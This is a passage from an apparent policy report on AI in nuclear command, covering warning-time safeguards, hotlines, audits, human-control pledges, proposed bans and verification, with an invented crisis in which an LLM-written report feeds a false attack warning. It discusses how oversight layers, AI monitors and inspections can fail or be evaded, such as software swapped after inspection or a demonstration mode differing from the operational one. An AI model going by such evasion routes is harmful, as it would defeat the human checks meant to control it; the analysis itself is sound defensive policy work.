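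A few more minutes can make a large difference. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, extending the time for explaining an alarm from 3 to 10 minutes cuts the share of alarms left unexplained from 42 to about 6 percent, with the share halving every 2.4 minutes. A government can gain this kind of time without changing its missiles. Orvia, for example, could have required its leaders to wait for the ground radar report before discussing a launch. That would have delayed the decision by four minutes and ended the crisis.

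Exercises can show how long crews take to restore full readiness and whether leaders who receive extra minutes use them to check the evidence. The worst failure would come during a crisis, if both sides hurried to restore readiness and each took the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Forces in storage or in garrison are also easier to destroy, and better tracking by AI adds to this risk for mobile missiles. A state with submarines at sea can accept the risk of de-alerting its land-based missiles, but one that depends on thirty truck-mounted launchers may think that doing so would invite a first strike.

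### Hotlines, incident protocols and exercise notices

A hotline lets leaders ask the other government what is happening before they act on an ambiguous signal. The Straits Times reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a dedicated US–China military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber operations could escalate faster than people can intervene. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to explain that an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

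The US account of the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi includes a bilateral channel for incidents involving "super intelligence" and a dialogue on its risks and benefits. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures because they are voluntary and have no means of enforcement or verification.

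A hotline is of little use unless both sides have agreed on an incident protocol that sets out what counts as an incident, who calls and what they must disclose. The European Leadership Network recommends regular tests and extending existing protocols to cover AI incidents and cyber disruption. An unannounced call at night would show how long it takes to reach someone with authority and relevant information. BOL News reports doubts about whether the present US–China military channel works in fast-moving crises. Leaders may also disbelieve what they are told, as both sides did in the Proud Prophet wargame, and convincing fake voices give them a new reason to doubt it.

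Exercise notifications explain unusual military movements before anyone has to interpret them. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War on conventional forces in Europe, states exchange military information, announce major military activities and consult when tensions rise. The ELN suggests similar notices for exercises that involve autonomous systems or forces able to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. A state could test the value of such notices by running its image-recognition software on images of past exercises and counting how many of the resulting alerts a notice would have explained.

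Notices help only if they reach the analysts and programs that assess the movements, and an aggressor could announce an exercise as cover for an attack. States can also give notice only of movements they have planned. Kelmark moved its trucks because of a flood, so no exercise schedule would have listed the movement, but a telephone call could have explained it.

### Reporting and audits

Kimball would require military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on how they use AI tools in nuclear operations and what they have done to reduce the risks. Independent auditors would check that they follow good practice. The reports would make it harder for a tool to spread from a low-risk use to a dangerous one without anyone deciding on it. For instance, an agency might approve a program to summarise newspapers and find two years later that attack forecasters depend on it.

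An auditor could test a report by choosing briefings at random and tracing every important claim back to its source. Finding a program missing from the report would show that the inventory is incomplete. Reports on secret systems can easily become vague, and auditors may lack clearance for the most important connections. A legislature could receive a classified version, though its members would need technical staff to understand it.

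### What makes human control effective

Most nuclear-armed states that have spoken on the subject promise to keep people in control of a launch. NTI asks what this means if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has left them so little time to decide that they need it to keep up. The European Leadership Network says effective control requires that leaders know when AI produced an assessment, can question it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. To question it well, they also need competence and another source of information.

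Petrov and the duty officer in the invented crisis both formally had a role in the warning process, but their situations were very different.

| Condition | Petrov in 1983 | Orvia's duty officer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a machine was involved | Yes | Only in part, because nothing showed that a language model had written the fuelling report |
| Time | Part of the 20 minutes before the predicted impact | One minute |
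| Competence | Knew what a real first strike would probably look like | Had two years' experience, but none of the software being wrong |
| Authority to refuse | No, as procedure required him to pass the warning on | Yes, on paper |
| Alternative source | His own knowledge of strategy | None that the software had not already combined |

Petrov lacked authority and made up for it by breaking the rules. The duty officer lacked an independent radar reading, which she could not have obtained by breaking rules. Giving officers more authority therefore helps little when they lack time or evidence. Even an officer with excellent evidence, however, will probably pass on a false alarm if she expects a court martial for holding it back.

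Evaluators can measure human control directly by giving officers a mixture of true and false warnings under realistic conditions and recording how often they reject each kind. Control is effective to the extent that officers reject false warnings more often than true ones. If an officer rejects 90 percent of both, her decision does not depend on whether the warning is true. Repeating the test with one condition changed, such as allowing three minutes for the decision instead of one, would show which shortage does the most harm and so which safeguard to add first.

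### The ELN framework and the Firebreaks project

Bianco and Paul offer a general method for finding such weaknesses. Their framework, which came out of a series of expert workshops, examines how six technologies together affect nuclear decisions: AI, drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. They argue that the combined effect is greater than the sum of the individual effects.

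The framework sorts risks into three levels. Technological risks, such as malfunctions and vulnerability to cyberattack, come from the equipment. Operational risks arise when people use it, and include automation bias, poor training and the loss of skills. Strategic risks affect relations between states, for instance when rivalry pushes a government to deploy a tool before testing it thoroughly. Bianco and Paul match the risks with four kinds of measure: continuing assessment, training, good practice, and public pledges. A separate checklist of open-ended questions is for governments that do not want to adopt the guardrails but might agree to examine themselves in private.

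This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also lets a government assess itself. Another weakness is that the framework assigns measures to each risk separately, so a ministry could answer every question about malfunction and automation bias without asking what happens when both occur at the same time. Bianco and Paul planned a digital tool to simulate the technologies' joint effect on top-level decisions, which might fill that gap.

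*Firebreaks*, a European Leadership Network project page, describes a joint effort with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to write a menu of detailed policies for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. The partners describe earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". They plan to assess the policies for the United States first, using tabletop exercises and other methods, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. This order is sensible because a rule that suits American warning conferences may not suit a country with three minutes of warning.

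The project's results are not listed in the contents of the November 2026 issue of *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's monthly journal. The issue does include remarks by Shanahan on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature by Darryl Scarborough in the same issue, argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Until the Firebreaks exercises produce findings, there is little public evidence about which of these safeguards work best in nuclear command.

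### What a state can do alone

A state can, on its own, separate its warning software from its launch systems, keep a radar channel free of AI, label its intelligence and review its own network. Bianco and Paul designed their measures to be adopted independently because they expect negotiations to take years or decades. A state can also announce its exercises without receiving notices in return, and it can de-alert some forces if it trusts the rest to survive. A hotline and any protocol for using it require another state to take part.

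A state that adopts guardrails alone protects itself mainly from its own mistakes. If Orvia had repaired its warning system, its leaders would have been less likely to launch in error, but Kelmark's leaders might still have believed a false warning about Orvia. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the benefit is likewise larger when both countries lower their alert levels than when only one does. Rivals also cannot see most of the technical guardrails, so these measures do little to reassure them.

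### Whether more layers make launch decisions safer

Every safeguard that adds equipment or a procedure to a complex system also adds a part that can fail. A monitor may block a genuine warning, and a locked-down network may delay a message that crews need. Extra checks may also make people careless, because each person expects somebody else to catch the error. In a hypothetical example, one careful officer stops 99 percent of false warnings. She is then replaced by three successive checks, where people relax and each check stops only 70 percent of the false warnings that reach it. Even if the checks' errors are independent, 2.7 percent of false warnings get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), up from 1 percent.

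The objection is sound, but it applies to some safeguards much more than to others. Removing a cable between warning software and launch equipment makes the system simpler, as does withdrawing an agent's access to a database. De-alerting slows a hurried decision and does not rely on any program working correctly, though it brings its own dangers if forces return to alert in a crisis. The objection applies most strongly to a second AI that supervises the first, since it adds software that may share the first one's faults and gives operators a reason to relax.

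A ministry can find out whether a new layer helps by running false and genuine warnings through the whole chain, with and without it, and comparing how many of each reach the president. Testing the layer alone would miss any change in how people behave at the other checks. If the new layer stops nothing that the other checks would have let through, the ministry should remove it, even if it works perfectly.

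## Bans: what states have accepted, what is proposed and what can be checked

No treaty prohibits any use of AI in nuclear command. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people do or should keep control of nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their wording. It lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. Some of the statements cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information it is based on.

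### What the pledges cover

Several of the commitments come from papers that governments submitted to review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

| Commitment | Key words | Does it cover what informs the decision? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French working paper, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Political pledge |
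| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Political pledge |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not in this clause | US law, as a statement of policy |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Political pledge |
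| Russian report to the same conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Description of Russian practice |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Not expressly | Political pledge |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not expressly | Support for a principle |

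Informing a decision includes validating a warning, estimating the chance of an attack and drawing up the options. Executing it means sending the order and carrying it out. "The decision to use" is only the choice made between these two steps. In the invented crisis, Orvia could have met the exact terms of the Biden–Xi promise, because its president alone would have decided whether to launch. The 2022 promise would have been harder to keep, because a program merged the evidence and an officer had one minute to approve the result. The 2022 paper does not define the conditions that make human control effective, so it is unclear whether her approval counted.

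The word "critical" in the 2022 paper would let a government exclude from its pledge an intelligence summary that an analyst outside NC3 produced with a language model. In its May 2026 report, the United States dropped the word and promised a human in the loop "in all cases". This may extend the pledge to every act of informing the president, or it may require only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, so the policy may not have changed.

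Section 1638 is the only item in the table that is law. Its clause on human action applies to carrying out a president's decision, so a president could act on a machine's warning without breaching it. Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle. A statement of policy like this guides officials but doesn't itself set a penalty or cut off funding, and Congress can repeal it without consulting any other state.

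Pakistan backs "meaningful human control" as a principle and urges nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but does not explain in its statement how it controls its own weapons. Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it opposes using the phrase in international agreements because international law does not define it. Russia would therefore object to the wording of a treaty that used the phrase, whatever the treaty's substance. Some states might more readily accept wording from the 2022 paper. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France all endorsed a 2024 document on responsible military AI that repeats the paper's phrase "informing and executing" almost exactly.

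In its own strategy of June 2022, Britain promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This does not rule out AI in those systems, but it is more specific than the other pledges about who must be in control.

### What the General Assembly demanded

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" that human control and oversight continue over all NC3 systems, including those with AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asks them to tell other states voluntarily how they put the policies into practice.

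The demand covers whole systems, not just critical actions, so it is broader than any national pledge. But it is not legally binding, and states need only share information "without prejudice to national security", which allows a government to share nothing. It also doesn't define control or oversight, so an officer who merely watches a warning program might count as overseeing it.

The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to an analysis by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the potential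 benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasons were similar. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage their systems and disclose information about them.

The Western objection is accurate but limited. The resolution mentions AI's benefits for verifying disarmament but none for warning or communications. It also takes note of the British and French pledge and the Biden–Xi statement, so a vote against it was not necessarily a retreat from either. Pakistan's complaint about risks outside NC3 resembles Shanahan's concern about adjacent systems, which a promise to oversee NC3 would not cover.

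Better drafting of the nuclear resolution might not win over the United States, which also opposed a broader resolution on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that a UN committee voted on the broader resolution in November 2025, on the same day it approved the nuclear one. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the broader resolution, though the United States had supported a similar one a year earlier. In its *Explanation of vote* on the broader resolution, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Britain and France did not vote against the broader resolution, so their objection seems to be to the nuclear resolution in particular.

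Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. States can use that session to negotiate a successor resolution, but they need not adopt one. A successor could usefully settle the questions that RSIS lists as open, such as how to define human control and how to hold states accountable for systems they keep secret.

Bilateral talks may be more acceptable to Washington. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice. The dialogue on "super intelligence" that Presidents Trump and Xi announced in September could become such a discussion. The topic is broad enough to include nuclear command but does not commit either side to discuss it.

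### The US defence bill for 2027

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule that would have more force than section 1638. The rule, in the committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, would categorically prohibit using AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

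The word "for" leaves some doubt about what the rule would ban. If it covers only software that makes the decision, a president could still follow an AI recommendation. A stricter reading would cover the recommendation too, because the president would then have used AI for the decision. A one-sentence summary in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) could also be read to mean that AI may launch nuclear weapons if people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". But in BillTrack50's (2026) summary of what appears to be the bill on which the committee based its draft, that condition applies only to lethal force by autonomous weapons. This fits Arms Control Today's description of the nuclear ban as categorical.

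Another part of the draft reinforces an existing ban on lowering the alert level of American land-based intercontinental missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). Lowering the alert level is one of the most robust safeguards. The act would therefore stop software from ordering a launch but keep those missiles ready for a president to launch on a false warning. The committee also asked for a briefing to Congress on the Pentagon's efforts to reduce nuclear and space risks with Russia and China, but this request does not require negotiations.

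None of this was law at the end of November 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a Senate motion to open debate on the committee's version of the bill fell short by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, and that the House of Representatives passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Democrats blocked the Senate motion in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that leaders of the two armed services committees were still finalising a compromise after the Thanksgiving break.

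If Congress does not pass a final text before 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and a new Congress with Democratic majorities starts again. The nuclear rule might well return, because Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the committee's AI language, is in line to chair the committee.

### From automated launch to "reckless integration"

The narrowest proposed ban covers launches that no person controls. A 2023 bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (AGORA, 2023), would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill defined an autonomous weapons system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It lapsed in January 2025. The 2026 Senate draft goes somewhat further because it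 has no exception for systems under meaningful human control and covers detonation as well as launch. Neither text forbids AI in early warning.

Kimball recommends a broader ban that would exclude AI from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed such a ban on 2 June 2026 in the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, but the committee did not include it in the defence bill. The ban would matter even if the president made every launch decision, because software could still influence which sites a strike would destroy and how the enemy would interpret the strike.

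In peacetime, planners can spend months checking a target list. During a war they may have to change it in minutes, for example when a mobile launcher moves from one forest to another. AI saves the most time during this retargeting, when people have the least time to find a mistake. A ban is also hardest to define for retargeting. A program that spots a truck in a satellite image is an intelligence tool, while one that assigns a warhead to the truck is selecting a target. A program that ranks thirty trucks by how likely they are to carry missiles might fall between the two. If an officer always strikes the top ten, the program has in effect selected the targets. A workable ban would have to specify whether ranking is allowed and whether a person must examine the evidence for each target.

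The broadest proposal comes from the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration of artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and launch systems" (quoted by the European Leadership Network). The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War adopted the declaration on 16 July 2026. More than 200 scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and others took part in the assembly. The declaration has political weight but does not bind any government.

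A treaty with that wording would cover every function of nuclear command, but it would ban only what is "reckless". A government that had tested its warning software and believed it had been careful would see no breach, even if a rival disagreed. A narrow ban on automated launch might therefore constrain states more than this broad one, unless negotiators replaced "reckless" with a list of forbidden uses or required tests. The European Leadership Network thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but would take time to negotiate. It suggests that states could begin in the meantime with voluntary exchanges about their principles for human control.

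None of these bans would clearly have prevented the crisis in Orvia. Orvia's software didn't launch missiles or choose targets, and the mistaken summary came from a naval intelligence office outside NC3. The Rome treaty might have covered the warning program if someone had judged it reckless before the crisis.

### Perimeter and the case for an American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system, so that it could strike back even if an American first strike killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It would pass launch authority to the official who operated it from a protected bunker only if it detected an explosion and had also lost its link to the leadership. It followed fixed rules and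 did not use machine learning. Some form of it may still be active.

Perimeter required an explosion, so a false radar echo like the one at Thule could not have met its conditions. A terrorist bomb that also cut the link to the leadership might have met them. In theory, leaders who trusted such a system could also be more patient, since they would not need to launch on warning to be sure of retaliation.

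Perimeter would meet most of today's pledges to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the proposed bans on automated launch would allow it, because a person in the bunker made the final choice. It would not meet Britain's promise of "human political control", because the official in the bunker was not a political leader. To rule out a new Perimeter, a government would have to specify who may decide to use nuclear weapons and forbid software to transfer that authority.

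In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own dead hand because hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president too little time to respond. An enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. In their view, such a surprise attack would gain nothing if retaliation were automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the article as a case for automation as a deterrent.

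An attack on the command system threatens even a country with missile submarines, because submarines protect the weapons but not the president or the radio stations that transmit the order. However, a system meant to make up for lost warning time would have to act before the first explosion. It would then depend on the same sensors that have produced false alarms, without Perimeter's requirement that a bomb had already gone off. More robust communications, or launch authority delegated in advance, would address the loss of leaders without relying on software to recognise an attack. With delegated authority, however, an officer could launch without orders.

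Critics also doubted that a human check on such a system would work. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes a study in which pilots said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they did trust it, and afterwards they told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had not. An officer who confirmed a false warning could give investigators a similarly sincere but mistaken explanation. The article also quotes Michael Horowitz, who feared a future in which a new Petrov "doesn't use his judgment", or "there is no Petrov".

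### Automation as a threat

Automation could also help an aggressor. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite retaliation. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz compare this kind of confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two cars speed towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a leader who lets a computer decide whether to launch gives up some control.

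They tested the idea with an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was switched on.

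The researchers ran the experiment three times in Britain. In the two public surveys, each person read one randomly assigned version. The survey of members of parliament was small, so each member read both versions in random order. After the first survey, the researchers made the difference between the versions less stark by removing a sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision.

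| Effect of the automated threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | Members of parliament, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Support for NATO using force despite the threat | Down | No significant difference | Down about 9 percentage points |
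| Estimated chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant difference |

In the first survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed using force when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported using force, so automation made the threat more effective but not decisive. *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of the study, points out that Britain has its own nuclear weapons, which makes it harder for Russia to make a believable threat.

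The results from members of parliament are harder to explain. They thought Russia was equally likely to carry out either threat, but they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that members may have been less certain of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. The difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten of the 117 members. Since everyone read both versions, some may also have guessed what the researchers were testing and answered accordingly.

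The only effect that was statistically significant in all three samples was that automation made some measure of the threat stronger. This shows that a leader might be tempted to use the tactic, but it is weak evidence that the tactic would work. The participants also accepted as fact that the system was on, while a real government would have to decide whether to believe it. Nobody asked how Russian leaders would feel about giving up control of their own weapons. The first survey found no significant increase in support for military spending, a drawback the researchers had expected for a state that made an automated threat.

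### What inspectors could see

How easily other states could detect an automated launch system depends partly on why it was built. A state that automates to frighten its rivals has to tell them, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it could do so through a demonstration, a public announcement or a private message. Any of these would give other states evidence that it had breached a ban, without an inspection. A treaty could also forbid states to claim that they have such a system, so that even a bluff would be a violation. A state that wants automation only as insurance can keep the system secret, although a secret system deters nobody, and inspectors would then have to find it.

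| Proposed ban | What inspectors might check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | Whether missile crews must act by hand, and whether any connection joins warning software to launch equipment | Software that sends crews a valid order the president never gave |
| AI selection of targets | Records of who proposed and approved each target, if the state shares them | Almost any use of AI, because a finished target list looks the same whoever wrote it |
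| "Reckless" integration | Test results and safety reviews, once the treaty defines "reckless" | Systems outside NC3 that feed information into it |

Missiles, consoles and cables are physical objects, which helps inspectors check for automated launch. They could watch an exercise and see two people turn their keys, but this would show only that people carry out launch orders. It would not show that a person gave the order, because crews check a message's codes and cannot tell whether a president or a program started it. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the command centre that writes the messages, and a nuclear-armed state would be especially reluctant to let them in.

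Software is also hard to verify because, soon after inspectors leave, an engineer can replace a program that waits for approval with one that does not. Inspectors who read the source code would also need to show that the computer was running it. They could check the program file with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and compare it on later visits without keeping a copy of the program. A matching hash would show that the file on that computer was unchanged, but not that the computer had used it between visits or that no other computer was connected. It would also not show how a machine-learning model would behave in an unfamiliar crisis.

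Random checks would help only if the state listed all its systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state declares 200 components and one of them contains forbidden software. Inspectors who examined ten at random would have a 5 percent chance of choosing it, and would need to examine 190 to have a 95 percent chance. If the state left that component off the list, inspectors would not find it even by checking every component listed.

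States also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspectors access. As RSIS notes, they design NC3 systems to be isolated and opaque. Inspection could weaken a warning system, because an inspector who learned how its program classifies missiles could help an enemy disguise an attack or fake one.

Declarations are the least intrusive alternative. A state could name the uses of AI it excludes, identify which official may order a launch and say whether software can transfer that authority. Other governments could not confirm these statements, but later evidence could contradict them if they were precise. For example, a leaked contract for automatic retargeting would plainly conflict with a declaration that no software changes nuclear targets, but would do little to show that a state had broken a vaguer promise of "human control".

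Demonstrations could add some evidence about particular equipment. A state might feed a false attack warning into a replica of its system, withhold human approval, and let foreign observers see that no launch order followed. The observers would have to trust that the replica matched the real system, since software can have one mode for demonstrations and another for operations. The demonstration would be more convincing if unapproved orders were blocked by a physical switch that observers could examine and no program could bypass.

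National auditors can see much more than foreign inspectors. The Senate's draft defence act would require autonomous systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a register of failures and near misses. It would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that covered systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. Foreign governments could read the law and the budget but would have to take the auditors' classified findings on trust.

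## Choosing between banning a use of AI and managing it

A ban can be worth adopting even if foreign inspectors could not verify it. A state that prevents software from launching its missiles lowers its own risk of a mistaken launch, whatever its rivals do. The case for banning other uses of AI is less clear, because a ban may remove a safety benefit or be so hard to define that officials cannot tell when someone has broken it.

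### Six criteria

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, sorts uses of AI by risk in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He considers a use less risky if its mistakes have minor consequences, companies are developing something similar, people have time to review the output, and evaluators can check the output against a clear right answer. He also sees less risk if the rest of the system can work without the AI and if an independent mechanism can contain a failure. Lin thinks these conditions are too different to put on one scale, so he would have officials look at how many a use meets.

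Counting how many of Lin's conditions a use of AI meets gives every condition the same weight. For example, a program that combines warning data might resemble commercial software that detects faults in factories. Evaluators could check it against ordinary space launches, and the old radar displays would still work if it failed. The program would meet half of the conditions, yet a president might have only minutes to act on its mistakes. The conditions also leave out what a state gives up by doing without a tool and whether anyone could enforce a ban, although Lin discusses both elsewhere in the article.

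Six criteria cover the risk of a use and the consequences of banning it:

- **Worst outcome:** the gravest result of a single error that nobody corrects.
- **Time to correct an error:** the interval between the error and a step that nobody can reverse, including the time it takes to notice that something is wrong.
- **Ability to test the use:** whether evaluators have enough cases with known answers.
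- **Dependence on other AI uses:** whether the tool takes its input from other AI or supplies input to it, so that their errors can combine.
- **Benefit forgone:** what a ban would cost, compared with the people and equipment that would do the work instead.
- **Ability to define and enforce a ban:** whether an official can tell which programs break the rule and find out who is using them.

The most important criteria are how bad the worst outcome could be and how much time there would be to correct an error. If an error could start a nuclear war before anyone had time to stop it, good test results are not enough, because no feasible number of tests can show that such an error is rare enough. If there is time to correct the error, the choice can depend on the other criteria.

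### Five uses compared

| Criterion | Automated launch | Attack-warning analysis | Target selection | LLM-written intelligence summaries | Warhead or equipment maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Nuclear war that nobody chose | Launch on a false warning, or a missed attack | A strike that widens a war | A false claim that makes an attack seem likely | A weapon that fails, or leaked design data |
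| Time to correct an error | None | Minutes | Months in peacetime, minutes in war | Hours to weeks, if a reader suspects an error | Usually days or longer |
| Ability to test | Poor | Good for space launches and sensor faults, poor for real attacks | Good for flight paths, poor for enemy reactions | Good, because reviewers can read the original messages | Good, because inspectors can examine the part |
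| Dependence on other AI | Very high if AI also produces the warning | High if it merges intelligence with sensor data | High if AI finds the targets | High if other programs read the summaries | Low |
| Benefit forgone | Small for a state whose forces can survive an attack | Possibly large | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Defining and enforcing a ban | Easy to define, hard to verify abroad | Hard, because warning centres have used software for decades | Hard where ranking becomes selecting | Very hard | Hard, and of little use |
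| Verdict | Ban | Manage, and keep one channel free of AI | Ban in wartime, manage in peacetime planning | Manage, but ban as input to warning software | Permit with ordinary safeguards |

**Automated launch.** People who disagree about most other uses of AI agree that it should not launch nuclear weapons on its own. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which judges each use separately, calls automated retaliation highly risky and says states should avoid it. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports using AI in nuclear planning but would never let a computer decide to use a nuclear weapon.

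In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), who oversaw arms control at the US State Department in 2020, suggests a possible exception. He writes that once all-out nuclear war has begun, there may be some logic in letting AI find and destroy the enemy's remaining weapons without human approval. He compares this to a warship's close-in gun, which the crew can switch to automatic when missiles are approaching. But the system would have to be ready in peacetime, and a false warning could persuade someone to switch it on. Limiting the damage of a war that is already catastrophic does not seem worth that risk.

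A ban that covers only the first launch order would leave another gap. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US official Pranay Vaddi imagines a president who approves one broad option and leaves autonomous weapons already in the region to strike their targets, with nobody approving each strike. Chris McGuire, the other former US official interviewed, would probably support a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems. NTI also wants to ban these systems, but only until engineers understand the technology better and have proved it.

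Guardrails are an acceptable alternative to banning AI from attack-warning analysis only if officers still receive readings that AI has not processed. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. The benefit may be real, but AI could also mistake false data for an attack. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the tape's data as a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside that data to recognise the mistake.

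**Target selection.** Kimball would exclude AI from all nuclear target selection, while Lin sees less risk in using it for peacetime plans. Ford thinks AI could help most during an attack, when a president has only a few minutes and a limited menu of prepared strikes. Software might quickly design an alternative that spares some targets and estimate how many civilians it would kill. But planners could get much of this benefit by using the software in peacetime to prepare a longer menu, which people could then check. A ban on using AI to select nuclear targets in wartime would still prevent the president from ordering a new option designed during the attack, but nobody would have time to examine such an option.

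Peters proposes a related tool that would predict the enemy's response. In his example, the United States considers a conventional strike to destroy a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam, and 2 percent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

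Peters concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use it. But nobody can show that it does, because there are no comparable nuclear crises against which to check a 2 percent forecast. Treating the forecast as only one input among several also offers less protection than it seems to. In exercises that Saltini ran for the European Leadership Network, leaders were more likely to trust AI advice that matched what they already believed. A commander could cite the 2 percent if they already wanted to strike the base and dismiss it if they didn't. In peacetime, such a tool could help planners think of possible reactions, but its probabilities should not guide a decision to strike.

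**Intelligence summaries.** Analysts can compare an AI-written summary with the original messages, so this use is easy to test, and mistakes are easy to correct if somebody looks for them. At a minimum, Shanahan would require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. A complete ban would be hard to define. Lin notes that staff in nuclear command almost certainly write reports on word processors that suggest the next words, a use of AI he considers entirely uncontroversial. A narrower ban on feeding AI-written summaries into warning software is more practical, because inspectors can look for the connection.

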